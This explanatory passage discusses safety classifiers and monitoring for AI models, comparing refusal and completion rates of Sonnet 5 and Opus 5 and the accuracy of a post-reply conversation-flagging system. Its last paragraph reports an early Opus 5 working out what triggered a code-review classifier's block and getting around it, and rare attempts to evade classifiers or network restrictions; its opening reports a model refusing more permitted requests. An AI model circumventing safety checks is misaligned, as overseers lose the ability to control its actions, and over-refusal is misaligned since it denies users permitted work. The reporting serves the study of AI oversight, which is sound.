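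Models that refuse requests themselves face the same trade-off. In the coding test, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4 per cent of malicious requests, about 3 percentage points more than Opus 5, but it completed only 91.6 per cent of permitted requests, compared with 99.8 per cent for Opus 5.

Monitoring can tolerate more errors than blocking because a false alarm does not interrupt the user. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. Claude flagged 78 per cent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had found, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 7 per cent of the conversations it flags would be harmful. The comparison leaves out any harmful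 conversation that both systems missed.

A model can also produce the input that defeats the classifier meant to check it. During Anthropic's internal use of an early version of Opus 5, a classifier that reviewed code changes wrongly blocked one of the model's changes. The model worked out what had triggered the block and found a way around it. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task.
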